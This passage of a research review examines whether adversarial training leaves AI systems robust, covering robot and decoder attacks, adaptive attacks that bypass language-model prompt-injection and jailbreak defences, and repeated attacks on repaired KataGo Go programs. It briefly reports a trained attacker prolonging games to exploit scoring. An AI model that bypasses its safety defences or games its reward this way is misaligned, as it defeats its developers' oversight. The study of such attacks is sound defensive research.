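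Other experiments found similar losses. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, compared ordinary simulated robots with robots that had trained in alternation with an attacker. With no attack, the robots trained against the attacker earned 14% to 30% less reward on four tasks. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retrained victims against three frozen attackers at once. The victims' training did not converge, and they became significantly worse at their normal task.

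Retraining often, but not always, makes a victim worse against normal opponents. In Bui and colleagues' experiments, victims retrained on the strongest attacker raised their win rate against a normal opponent from 71% to 87% in Kick and Defend and from 62% to 72% in You Shall Not Pass. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, retraining on Gleave and colleagues' kind of attacker lowered the win rate from 93% to 76%. In sumo between four-legged robots, every retrained victim got worse.

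If each round of retraining reduces ordinary skill, a developer may have to stop long before attackers run out of exploits.

### An error-correction decoder

Quantum computers make frequent errors, so they repeatedly take measurements to check for them. A decoder is a conventional program that uses these measurements to infer whether an error has corrupted the stored information. Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a neural-network decoder trained on experimental data from Google. Each input had only eight bits, from four locations at two points in time.

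The attacker received inputs that the decoder had correctly judged error-free, and could flip bits one at a time. Its reward was the rise in the decoder's estimated probability of an error. After 4,000 training episodes, it caused a false alarm on 91.2% of 9,206 test inputs with an average of 1.02 flips, overwhelmingly choosing the same bit.

Ikeda then froze the attacker, used it to produce altered inputs, and retrained the decoder on these and the original data. The known attacker's success rate fell from 91.2% to 16.2%. Accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from about 96% to 94.5%.

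A new attacker, trained from scratch against the retrained decoder, succeeded mostly by flipping a different bit. Successful attacks on the original bit fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. Ikeda proposes repeating the cycle of attack and retraining until no attack that flips one or a few bits works easily.

The weak point clearly moved, but it is harder to say whether the decoder became safer overall, because Ikeda gives no total success rate for the new attacker. The decoder also takes only eight bits, so a developer could check all 256 possible inputs without training an attacker. Flipping a bit can turn one genuine measurement into another, for which "error" may be the better answer, so part of this weakness may be impossible to remove without losing accuracy. The study illustrates the sceptics' pattern well, but it is poor evidence that there are many exploits to find.

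### An attacker that removes options

Further training may fail even against the attack the victim is training on. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker that removes some of the victim's legal moves before it chooses. The victim trained for 500 episodes, the attacker made one update, and the two alternated in this way for 20 to 25 rounds. One experiment, in Leduc poker, compared four conditions:

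| When the attacker removed moves | Victim's average reward per hand |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in the final test | −0.58 |
| During continued training and in the test | −2.65 |
| During training from scratch and in the test, with the removals fixed | −2.71 |

Continued training recovered none of the loss, and the victim ended up losing more than four times as much as when it met the attack unprepared. This is probably because one learning agent played both seats, so while the victim practised with fewer moves, its opponent practised exploiting that restriction. The opponent in the second row had no such practice.

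Kujur also tried two defences. Removing moves at random during training helped modestly, giving a reward of −1.82, compared with −2.45 for standard training. Training on a persistent set of random removal patterns did not help (−2.64).

Removing moves changes the game and lowers the best result that any victim could guarantee, so the loss does not show that a repaired exploit has come back. Part of the loss would occur however well the victim was trained, and the experiment does not separate that part from a failure to learn. Kujur also did not train a new attacker against a hardened victim.

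The study does support a narrower sceptical point, about attacks that the training game leaves out. In Kuhn poker, an even smaller game, an attacker that replaced the victim's chosen moves with other legal ones lowered the victim's reward from −0.02 to −0.24. An attacker that removed moves lowered it to −1.01 with the same training budget. A developer who hardened the victim only against replaced moves would have missed the more damaging attack.

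### Language models trained on fixed attacks

Some defences for language models train the model on attacks prepared in advance, in the hope that it will also learn to resist new ones. Nasr and colleagues tested three of these. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injections, and Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The training attacks for all three came from a mix of programmed rules and optimisation.

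Attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark. When Nasr and colleagues tuned an automated attack to this defence, the rate in the same setting rose to 96%. Their adaptive attacks also succeeded in every test case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. These were three of the 12 defences they tested, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

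Nasr and colleagues blame the fixed sets of attacks. These sets are small, which makes overfitting likely, and a real attacker has every reason to try attacks outside them. Human attackers also did better than automated search. On a selected group of tests, participants in a human red-teaming contest collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

These results confirm that tests on known attacks can mislead. They are less informative about how much the defences help in practice, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets to see whether each defence could be broken. They did not measure how much harder each defence made the attack.

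### Attacks optimised inside the loop

Nasr and colleagues write that training on fixed or weak attacks fails, but they concede that optimising the attacks during training has given meaningful robustness to the kinds of attack optimised. They have in mind work on image classifiers, including that of Mądry and colleagues.

Most of the sceptics' best-known cases did not use such a loop. The humanoid runner and the decoder each retrained once against a frozen attacker, the decoder on examples that its attacker had produced. The three language-model defences trained on prepared datasets. Only the poker experiment alternated between training the attacker and training the victim, and in that experiment the attack changed the game itself. These cases show that a single repair is unreliable, but they don't show whether a full loop would do better.

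Data Sentinel, another defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, comes closer to a full adversarial training loop. It detects prompt injections, and its developers fine-tuned it with a minimax objective to make it more sensitive to adaptive attacks. They reported that it missed almost none, but Nasr and colleagues' learned attacker bypassed it in every case. A minimax objective can prepare a defence only for attacks that its inner search finds, and that search may have been too weak or too narrow.

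Simulated robots provide a fairer test. In a method called ATLA, the victim trains in alternation with a learned attacker that alters the victim's sensor readings within a fixed limit. The fresh attackers used for testing work under the same limit, so their attacks are of the kind the victim trained on. The concession implies that the victim should resist them.

Andam and colleagues tested two versions of ATLA on three robots and recorded the worst result from their large set of learned attackers. The victims lost between 55% and 96% of their normal reward. A two-legged walker's reward, for example, fell from 6,132 to 222.

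Those figures do not show what the loop achieved, because the comparison has no undefended robot. Zheng and colleagues included one in theirs. The table gives the lowest average reward each robot earned under five kinds of learned attack. The last column is for robots trained without a learned attacker but penalized for changing their actions when their sensor readings changed slightly.

| Robot | Undefended | Trained in a loop (ATLA) | Trained with the penalty |
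|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 80 | 639 | 1,282 |
| Walker | 895 | 991 | 3,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 1,696 | 2,984 |
| Ant (four legs) | 188 | 0 | 2,643 |

The loop gave Hopper and HalfCheetah partial protection and the other two robots almost none. The penalty did better on all four. This fits the sceptics' diagnosis quite well. Small changes in the readings cause large changes in behaviour, and training directly against that fault worked better than training against an attacker that exploits it. In Andam and colleagues' tests, the penalty also beat both versions of ATLA on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but on the walker its worst result was 401, compared with 1,624 for the better version of ATLA.

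Optimists can reply that the attackers in these loops were too weak. Mądry and colleagues checked how reliable their inner search was, but a learned attacker has no comparable check. Andam and colleagues found that the best attacker settings differ from one defence to the next. This makes weak attackers a more plausible explanation, because settings that work early in training may work badly once the victim has changed. Optimists who reply this way can keep the minimax argument, but they must accept that alternating training, as actually run on these robots, often falls well short of the robustness it aims for.

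Some evidence also counts against this view. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), an earlier version of Lee and colleagues' study of altered motor commands, describes training new attackers against robots that had been hardened against only a frozen attacker. In the three training runs where hardening had clearly worked, the robots also withstood the new attackers. The Pong agents also gave up fewer points to newly trained opponents after hardening. So retraining can protect against new attackers, at least when the game is simple or the attacker can make only small changes.

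## Whether a repair carries over to new attacks: the patched Go programs

Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether a defence learned from some attacks also protects against others. Go is a harder case than Pong or the altered motor commands. The developer of KataGo repaired the program against a known attack, and researchers then trained new attackers against three successive repaired versions.

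### Why Go is a favourable test

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than in most other domains. The best Go programs play far better than any human, so a failure is unlikely to come from a general lack of skill. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone attacking a language model can write anything. Because Go is zero-sum, an optimal player would be both strong and robust, so a program need not give up ordinary strength to become robust. The attack that prompted the repairs also follows a pattern that people can learn to recognise, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against it.

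In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) put the number of possible Go positions at about 10^172, so no program can play optimally and every program must have weak spots. They expected these to be hard to find, because a program that practises against itself should already have run into the easy ones.

### How KataGo learns and searches

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to explore promising continuations one position at a time. Each position explored is called a visit, and more visits usually mean stronger play.

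KataGo learns by self-play, in which it plays games against itself and uses search to choose the moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search results and its winning estimates to the actual outcomes. The improved network plays the next games.

KataGo needs few visits per move to play at a superhuman level. Tseng and colleagues estimate that its December 2023 network has a rating of 3,951 at 64 visits per move, above the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. The victims discussed below that used at least 512 visits were therefore all well above human level, except for one experimental network that needed far more search to reach that level.

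The attackers are much smaller networks, and they used 600 visits per move in every test reported here. Unlike the victim's search, an attacker's search queries the opponent's network to predict the reply when it reaches the opponent's turn, so the attacker needs gray-box access.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

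Wang and colleagues' first attacker used a simpler trick. It lured KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked in 99.9% of games. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. They then trained against the patched program, and the attacker found a completely different weakness. The cyclic attack works as follows:

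1. The attacker places a small group of stones, and the victim builds territory around it.
2. The victim's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties.
4. The victim could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties, but it plays elsewhere.
5. The attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

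The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo's strongest network of June 2022 at 4,096 visits, and 72% at 10 million visits. Yet it loses to amateurs. Its wins come from one specific mistake by KataGo.

### KataGo's own repair

The rule against early passing stopped every form of the first trick. Nobody had a comparable rule for rings, so KataGo had to learn the defence. Large rings rarely come up in ordinary self-play, so it had had few chances to learn from its mistakes. In December 2022 its developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. He added more positions as online Go players found other kinds of ring, and the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

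In this form of adversarial training, unlike in the loop described earlier, the victim never plays the attacker. Tseng and colleagues note that the victim learns more per game from hand-written positions than from playing the attacker. Writing those positions requires someone who understands both Go and the weakness.

The same technique had worked on another problem. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the "flying dagger", a notoriously difficult corner opening, and training on positions from it eventually corrected this. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. But the flying dagger is one known sequence with its variations, while a ring can form in many places and shapes.

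The repair worked against the original attacker. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the website of the Go attack project, reports that the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that attacker, even without search. The December 2023 network never lost to it.

### New attackers against the repaired networks

Wang and colleagues resumed training the original attacker against the May 2023 network, and the attacker started winning again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, starting each time from the attacker trained against the May 2023 network. They also trained a fresh attacker, the "gift" attacker, against the December 2023 network.

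In the table, each retuned cyclic attacker has the name of the network it trained against.

| KataGo network | Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (unrepaired) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| June 2022 (unrepaired) | Original cyclic | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | May 2023 cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | May 2023 cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
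| December 2023 | December 2023 cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | December 2023 cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | December 2023 cyclic | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | May 2024 cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | May 2024 cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The 17.5% comes from only 40 games, so it is a rough figure.

The first retuned attacker made a modest change, capturing a ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner. The December 2023 attacker gave the group inside the ring a distinctive shape. In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, the victim had loosely surrounded the inner group by move 98, and the attacker completed the shape at move 122. The victim could have escaped as late as move 210 but lost the ring at move 217, despite searching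 65,536 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues reported the new attacks, and in February 2024 Wu added positions from both the December attacker and the gift attacker to KataGo's training. By May the December attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The December attacker's win rate fell faster than the original attacker's had after the first repair, which had taken several hundred million training steps. Perhaps what KataGo had already learned about rings made the new ones easier to learn.

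Even so, the next attacker won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits by building a bigger, oblong ring. It also won 35% of games against the older December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the attacker trained against that network. So KataGo already had this weakness in December, and the February repair did not remove it. Gleave and colleagues found the same with their humanoid runner.

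These results support the sceptics, who doubt that repairs carry over to new attacks. Each repair stopped the attacks it covered, but a variant of the same attack soon succeeded. The variants look much alike to people, and the correct play hardly changes between them: capture the small group inside the ring in time. A person who had learned to do that against one ring could do it against the others, whereas KataGo had to learn the variants more or less separately.

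The repairs still helped, since no attacker did as well against a repaired network as the original attacker did against the unrepaired one. The December attacker almost always built the same inner shape, and Tseng and colleagues suspect the repair had left it fewer shapes that worked. But the attackers' win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% to 75% over the three repaired networks, even though KataGo had received 4.7 times as much training with seeded positions by May 2024 as by May 2023. The attackers differed in how long and how well they trained, so the rise does not show that the later networks were weaker, but it does make it hard to argue that the repair was close to complete.

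Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Tseng's co-authors, also tested whether a person could use the attacks. After studying the game records, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network without computer help:

- With the December attacker's strategy, Pelrine won at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts.
- With the larger ring, Pelrine won on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

In the first of these wins, Pelrine added a diversion that the trained attacker does not seem to use. Near the end, one move both threatened to capture a valuable string of stones and took a liberty from the ring. KataGo lost the string, passed up its last chance to save the ring, and lost the ring too. An outsider can therefore carry out an attack that somebody else has found without having access to the network.

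### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues started the gift attacker from a half-trained network that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, hoping that it would explore more widely. During training it learned to prolong many games to the move limit with long fights, because scoring the unfinished board might wrongly have given it a win. They first counted such games as losses and then penalised them more heavily than losses, and the behaviour disappeared. The finished attacker had found a weakness that does not involve rings of stones.

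It relies on a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The rule stops players from capturing and recapturing the same stones forever. The attack runs like this:

1. The attacker has a dead group inside the victim's territory. The group has one eye and needs a second to live. A single stone of the victim's stands next to it.
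2. The victim places a second stone beside the first, for no good reason. This is the gift.
3. The attacker captures both stones by placing one of its own.
4. The victim would normally take that stone back at once, leaving the group dead. But this would recreate the position from before the gift, so the superko rule forbids it.
5. The victim has to play somewhere else. Unless that move makes a threat that the attacker must answer, the attacker uses its next turn to complete a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

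*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which the victim rated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The attacker pushed into the victim's territory at moves 117 and 127 with stones that should eventually have died. The victim offered its first gift at move 206, when accepting it would not yet have saved any of the attacker's stones. After move 263, the attacker had an eye at the top of the board, and any further gift there would be fatal. The victim made one at move 344, and the attacker captured two stones at move 345 and completed its second eye at move 347. The victim still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and lost the game.

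The mistake is odd, because KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and the gift would gain nothing even without the rule. David Wu offered an explanation in the discussion under *Beyond the board*, a post about the results. The exact form of the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. Wu found that the network's raw outputs for the gift positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. The network had probably learned that the shape is harmless without learning the rare exception.

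Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions. So the gift attacker, like the one with the bigger ring, found a weakness the program already had.

More search protects against the gift attack much better than against the cyclic one. The gift attacker's win rate drops sharply once the victim has more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack at 1 visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. The punishment comes two or three moves after the gift, so a search that looks slightly further ahead finds it, but in the cyclic attack the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

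It is unclear whether this repair will last. Tseng and colleagues did not report retuning the gift attacker against the May 2024 network, so the 0% is a result against a known attacker. The repair might hold, because the gift depends on one specific shape and a short sequence of moves. In that respect it is more like the flying dagger, which seeded positions did fix.

### A network without convolutions

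The cyclic attack also works against strong programs other than KataGo, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. Most or all of these use a convolutional network, in which each layer computes the value at a point from nearby points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging groups that fails when the group is large.

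Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and can combine information from any of them in a single layer. Their training recipe was similar to KataGo's, but they used only the transformer's own self-play games so that the program could not learn the weakness from KataGo's games. They trained networks of 4, 8 and then 16 layers, starting each larger one on games played by the smaller ones.

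The resulting program was strong but needed much more search than KataGo. Its estimated rating was 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just short of the human record, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. It reached ninth place on a public Go server. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on this experiment, describes three games against professionals, of which the program won two. It lost the other after Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the flying dagger opening. The program had trained without the seeded positions that corrected KataGo's play in that opening. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a rematch, which the program won.

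The original cyclic attacker, with no further training, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After retuning, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, where the transformer was stronger than any human. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that visit count and found this the easiest of the human cyclic attacks to carry out.

The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13 by 13 board. If the problem were that 16 layers are too few to judge a large ring, it should have done much better on a board that small, where a ring is smaller and everything is closer together. The unrepaired KataGo was vulnerable down to 12 by 12, so the transformer's advantage was small at best.

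The experiment rules out convolution as a necessary cause, since a program without it has the same weakness, but the type of network may still matter. Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network in the same way. It became vulnerable to the original attacker at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength. A much deeper transformer might also do better.

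KataGo's training website now lists several networks newer than those tested, including a large one from April 2026 that is its strongest. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has also released transformer networks and that they analyse games significantly better. The published results against these attackers appear to stop at the May 2024 network. Every victim in these tests was already very strong, so greater strength alone is not a good reason to expect the newer networks to resist. They may well have trained on more seeded positions, but only tests against newly trained attackers could show how much that has helped.

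### Why the weakness persists

With convolution ruled out as the root cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. A program that plays itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots. If the network rates a large ring as safe, the player who could capture it does not try, so the mistake goes unpunished and training does not correct it. A different opponent might stumble on the capture.

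The transformer's training history fits this account. Its vulnerability to the cyclic attack appeared early in training and showed no sign of declining as the program got stronger. But the case that self-play is the cause rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. A more direct test would be to train an equally strong program against a varied set of opponents, for example with PSRO, and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues suggested this approach but did not try it.

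Another experiment suggests that self-play is not necessary for the weakness either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two 10-block networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One network was purely convolutional, and the other, ResTNet, had three transformer blocks among its convolutional ones. Ju and colleagues took openings in which the ring was already there from 24 games that the original cyclic attacker had played against KataGo. Each network then played 30 games from each opening.

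| Network | Error in judging who owns the ring | Games in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional only | 2.58 | 70.44% |
| ResTNet | 1.07 | 23.91% |

The attack worked against the convolutional network most of the time, even though the network had been trained on human games. Human players presumably don't form many large rings either. If so, the main problem may be that large rings are rare in the training games, whether people or programs play them.

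ResTNet's better result shows that network design can matter a great deal. It is not evidence that ResTNet is robust, because the attacker had trained against KataGo and never adapted to ResTNet. The vision transformer also lost only 2.5% of games to that attacker at 512 visits, but a retuned version of the attacker later beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 visits. Ju and colleagues also used small networks and compared them in ordinary play only with some of KataGo's weaker ones.

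David Wu suggested a more specific explanation of the mistake in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a discussion of the original attack. In his explanation, networks learn to judge a group by passing along its stones and adding up the liberties. This works for a group with ends, but on a large ring the count includes the same liberties two or three times, so the group looks much safer than it is. A correct method would be harder to learn and use more of the network's capacity, which is not worthwhile when large rings are so rare. Small rings cause no trouble because they are very common, a few layers can cover the whole shape, and the network needs to recognise them anyway to count eyes.

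In the same discussion, Wu argued that the pattern of failures supports this explanation, because KataGo solves other problems about whether a group will live when no large ring is present, and fails specifically when one is. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11 by 11 board that contained a ring and that Black was winning. At 512 visits, their transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With the ring intact, the transformer needed more search to correct its estimate, which fell to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

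This test shows clearly that the ring itself causes the error, but it does not show that the network counts liberties in the way Wu describes. His account does not depend on convolution, since a transformer could learn the same shortcut. It is also compatible with the self-play explanation, because the shortcut would be easy to learn and self-play would seldom produce a game that exposed it.

Neither account fully explains why repairs carry over so poorly, since a network that had learned the correct method for one ring should be able to use it on all of them. In his comments on *Beyond the board*, Wu suggests that KataGo instead learns about particular kinds of ring, and that there are a great many kinds. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and the surrounding groups can have different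 numbers of liberties. Even ten features with two options each would give 1,024 combinations.

Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for KataGo to learn them reasonably well. It produces few fights with rings, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights does not seem to transfer well enough. An attacker needs only one kind of ring that still works and has little reason to look for others once it finds one, so the developer learns about one or two weaknesses at a time while many remain. On this view, each repair works, but only against a narrow set of attacks, and enough repairs might eventually cover the whole class. Tseng and colleagues tried to achieve this by automating the search for new attacks and repeating it over nine rounds.

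## Whether more rounds use up the attacks: nine rounds in Go

Each of KataGo's repairs stopped the attacks it covered, but a new variant soon succeeded. Optimists can reply that two or three repairs are too few. If a program has a limited number of weaknesses, a developer who keeps finding and fixing them will eventually fix them all. Sceptics expect a new attacker to succeed however many rounds came before. Tseng and colleagues tested this by alternating attack and repair for nine rounds, until they had used up their computing budget.

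### How the rounds ran

The victims are V0 to V9 and the attackers are A0 to A9. V0 was the June 2022 KataGo network, which predated KataGo's own repair, and A0 was the original cyclic attacker. In round 1, V0 trained against a frozen A0 and became V1. Then A0 trained against a frozen V1 and became A1. Later rounds repeated both steps with the newest victim and attacker. No victim trained against A9, so A9 served as a test of V9.

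In this loop the victim played full games against the attacker instead of using hand-written positions. These games made up 18% of the total, whereas only a few tenths of a per cent of KataGo's games had started from seeded positions. Tseng and colleagues were willing to lose some ordinary strength for robustness.

They chose 18% after trial runs. When the victim plays itself it learns from both players' moves, but when it plays the attacker it learns only from its own, so a self-play game yields twice as much data. With 82% self-play games, the share of the data that comes from self-play is

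(2 × 82) / (2 × 82 + 18) ≈ 90%

In the trials, a share of 80% or less often made the victim much weaker against the original network. A share of 95% or more slowed the victim's progress against the attacker.

Once a victim's win rate against the attacker had levelled off, Tseng and colleagues picked the version with the best results, preferring one from a stable stretch of training. V1's win rate levelled off after about 16 million training steps, but they continued to 61 million, hoping it would stop losing altogether. It never did.

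Tseng and colleagues started each attacker against a victim with few visits per move, and raised the number each time the attacker was winning often enough, usually 75% of games. They wanted each attacker to beat a victim that searched a lot, but this came to require too much compute. The victim reached 1,024 visits during training in rounds 1 and 2, 256 in rounds 3 and 4, and only 32, 16, 64 and 16 in rounds 5 to 8. From round 6, the researchers mostly gave each attacker a fixed amount of training, whether or not it was winning. A9 trained for longer than that and reached 512 visits.

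The two sides also differed in how many games they kept from earlier rounds. Both learned from a sliding window of recent games. The victims had a large window and short retraining, so games from every earlier round were still in the window at the end. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it helped the victims keep their old defences. The attackers had a smaller window and trained for much longer, so each round's new games completely replaced those from the previous round.

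### Every attacker against every victim

After the last round, Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every victim. With at least 16 visits per move, a victim typically beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its latest training opponent, but rarely 100%.

An attacker usually beat the victim it had trained against, and when it did, it also beat all the earlier victims.

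Three attackers, A5, A6 and A8, did badly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues think this is more likely because the attackers kept refining the first attack that partly worked than because V5, V6 and V8 were especially robust. A9 beats those three victims, and every other victim in the series, even at 4,096 visits.

The Go results had none of the reversals that a loop going in circles would produce. In the rock-paper-scissors loop, V3 would play rock again and lose to A0, an attacker from three rounds earlier, and A2 would lose to V0, the first victim. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play relies on the assumption that a policy that beats its latest opponent also beats the earlier ones, which is false in rock-paper-scissors. In these nine rounds, the assumption largely held for both sides.

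*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that real games, including Go, combine differences in overall strength with cycles among strategies of similar strength, so training needs a population of strategies. The cyclic attack even creates a cycle across very different levels of skill, since amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. In the nine rounds, however, each repair lasted, so the victim accumulated defences instead of going around in a cycle.

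The attackers' success against old victims is less encouraging. Their training data no longer included games against those victims, so the attacks must carry over from newer victims to older ones. If A9 can beat V0, V0 probably already had the weakness that A9 exploits, and nine rounds of adversarial training did not remove it.

At 4 visits, the victims remained vulnerable throughout, even to attackers they had trained against. With so little search, a program depends almost entirely on its network's initial evaluation of the position. Some of the protection at higher visit counts may therefore come from search correcting the network's mistakes rather than from the network learning to avoid them.

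### Attacks on the final victim

V9 faced three attackers it had not trained against. A9 continued training from A8, the "atari" attacker started from the same half-trained network as the gift attacker, and the "stall" attacker started from A0. The last two had never played V1 through V8, so they are closer to what an outsider could train after release.

| Attacker | V9's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
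|---|---|---|
| A9 | 4,096 | 59% |
| A9 | 65,536 | 42% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% |
| Stall | 512 | 91% |
| Stall | 4,096 | 5% |

The win rates depend heavily on the visit count. In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues report a 90% win rate for A9 but don't give the visit count, and the figure presumably comes from a test with less search. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) also omits the visit count when it reports that the final attacker won 81% of games, a figure that belongs to the atari attacker at 512 visits.

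V9 is still far above human level at 512 visits, so the atari and stall attackers successfully attacked it by any reasonable standard. These two attackers and the gift attacker also won games while searching less than their victims. Tseng and colleagues kept each victim at 512 visits and reduced the attackers' search from the usual 600. The attackers won between 55% and 91% of games with 64 visits, and between 13% and 29% with no search.

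V9 was still harder to beat than V0. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker had won 97% of games against V0, but no attacker came close to that rate against V9, and the atari and stall attackers almost stopped winning. In Tseng and colleagues' terms, V9 has inference-compute robustness against the atari attacker but not against A9.

Despite the 4% and 5%, V9 may not be safe from outsiders when it searches a lot. The atari attacker's progress had stalled by the end of its training, but the original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against high search. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which attackers would find such a strategy. They had expected the stall attacker to do better than the atari attacker at high visit counts, because it started from a program that already beat a strong victim, but it did no better.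 A9 trained against at most 512 visits, yet it wins 42% of games at 65,536.

A9 had an advantage that an outsider would normally lack, because it came from a series of attackers that had trained against every version of the victim. But its attack also worked against KataGo's December 2023 network, which A9 had never trained against and which KataGo's developer had hardened separately, in a different way. A9 won 66% of games against that network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096.

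Adversarial training also made V9 somewhat weaker in ordinary play. V0 won 66% of games against V9 when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues put V9's rating at that setting at 5,017, which is 107 points below V0's but still far above any human's. This loss is modest, and smaller than the losses in some of the robot experiments.

### Small differences between rings

All the attackers in the series used the cyclic attack, but each built a somewhat different ring or put a different group inside it:

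- **A1** kept a small living group inside the ring and led the victim to build a ring with an eye.
- **A2** put a very large group inside.
- **A3** moved the ring towards the centre of the board, with less regular shapes.
- **A4 to A6** used a small inner group and changed the order of play. The earlier attackers had usually let the victim claim territory around the inner group. These three claimed the territory themselves and let the victim invade it, which cut off the inner group and closed the ring.
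- **A7 and A8** built inner groups containing kos, places where the two players could take turns capturing a single stone. A7 usually had two or three of them and A8 one.
- **A9** began with two kos, then dropped them during training and settled on a small diamond, which the victim surrounds with a square.

The two attackers from outside the series found rings as well. The atari attacker uses a shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones of one colour with a one-point gap between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays at the other. The attack works like this:

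1. The attacker leads the victim to build a large ring that includes several bamboo joints.
2. It surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones "in atari", meaning that the victim could capture them on its next move.
3. It threatens to split one of the joints.
4. The victim fills the gap to keep the joint connected, which uses up one of the ring's last liberties.
5. The attacker captures the whole ring.

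At step 4, the victim could save itself by capturing any of several stones in atari. Instead, it plays the move that is usually right for a bamboo joint, which loses the game here.

The stall attacker passes on its first few moves and then builds a ring much like the original one. When the attacker plays Black, V9 could pass in reply and win immediately, because White receives bonus points for moving second. A default setting in KataGo prevents this. Turning the setting off defeats the stall attacker when it plays Black, but Tseng and colleagues expected that training with the setting off would have produced another cyclic attack instead.

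None of these differences matters much to a person. The defender has to capture the inner group in time against the usual rings, and only has to avoid filling its own last liberty against the atari attacker. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could make the right decision virtually every time, and that someone who knew how to beat one attack in the series would almost certainly know how to beat them all. V9 therefore fails even the weakest version of their human-robustness test.

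The same differences decided games for the networks. V9 had learned to beat rings with large inner groups, small inner groups and inner groups with kos, but it still lost to a ring around a small diamond. This fits David Wu's suggestion that KataGo learns about particular kinds of ring.

### A failed method or an unfinished one

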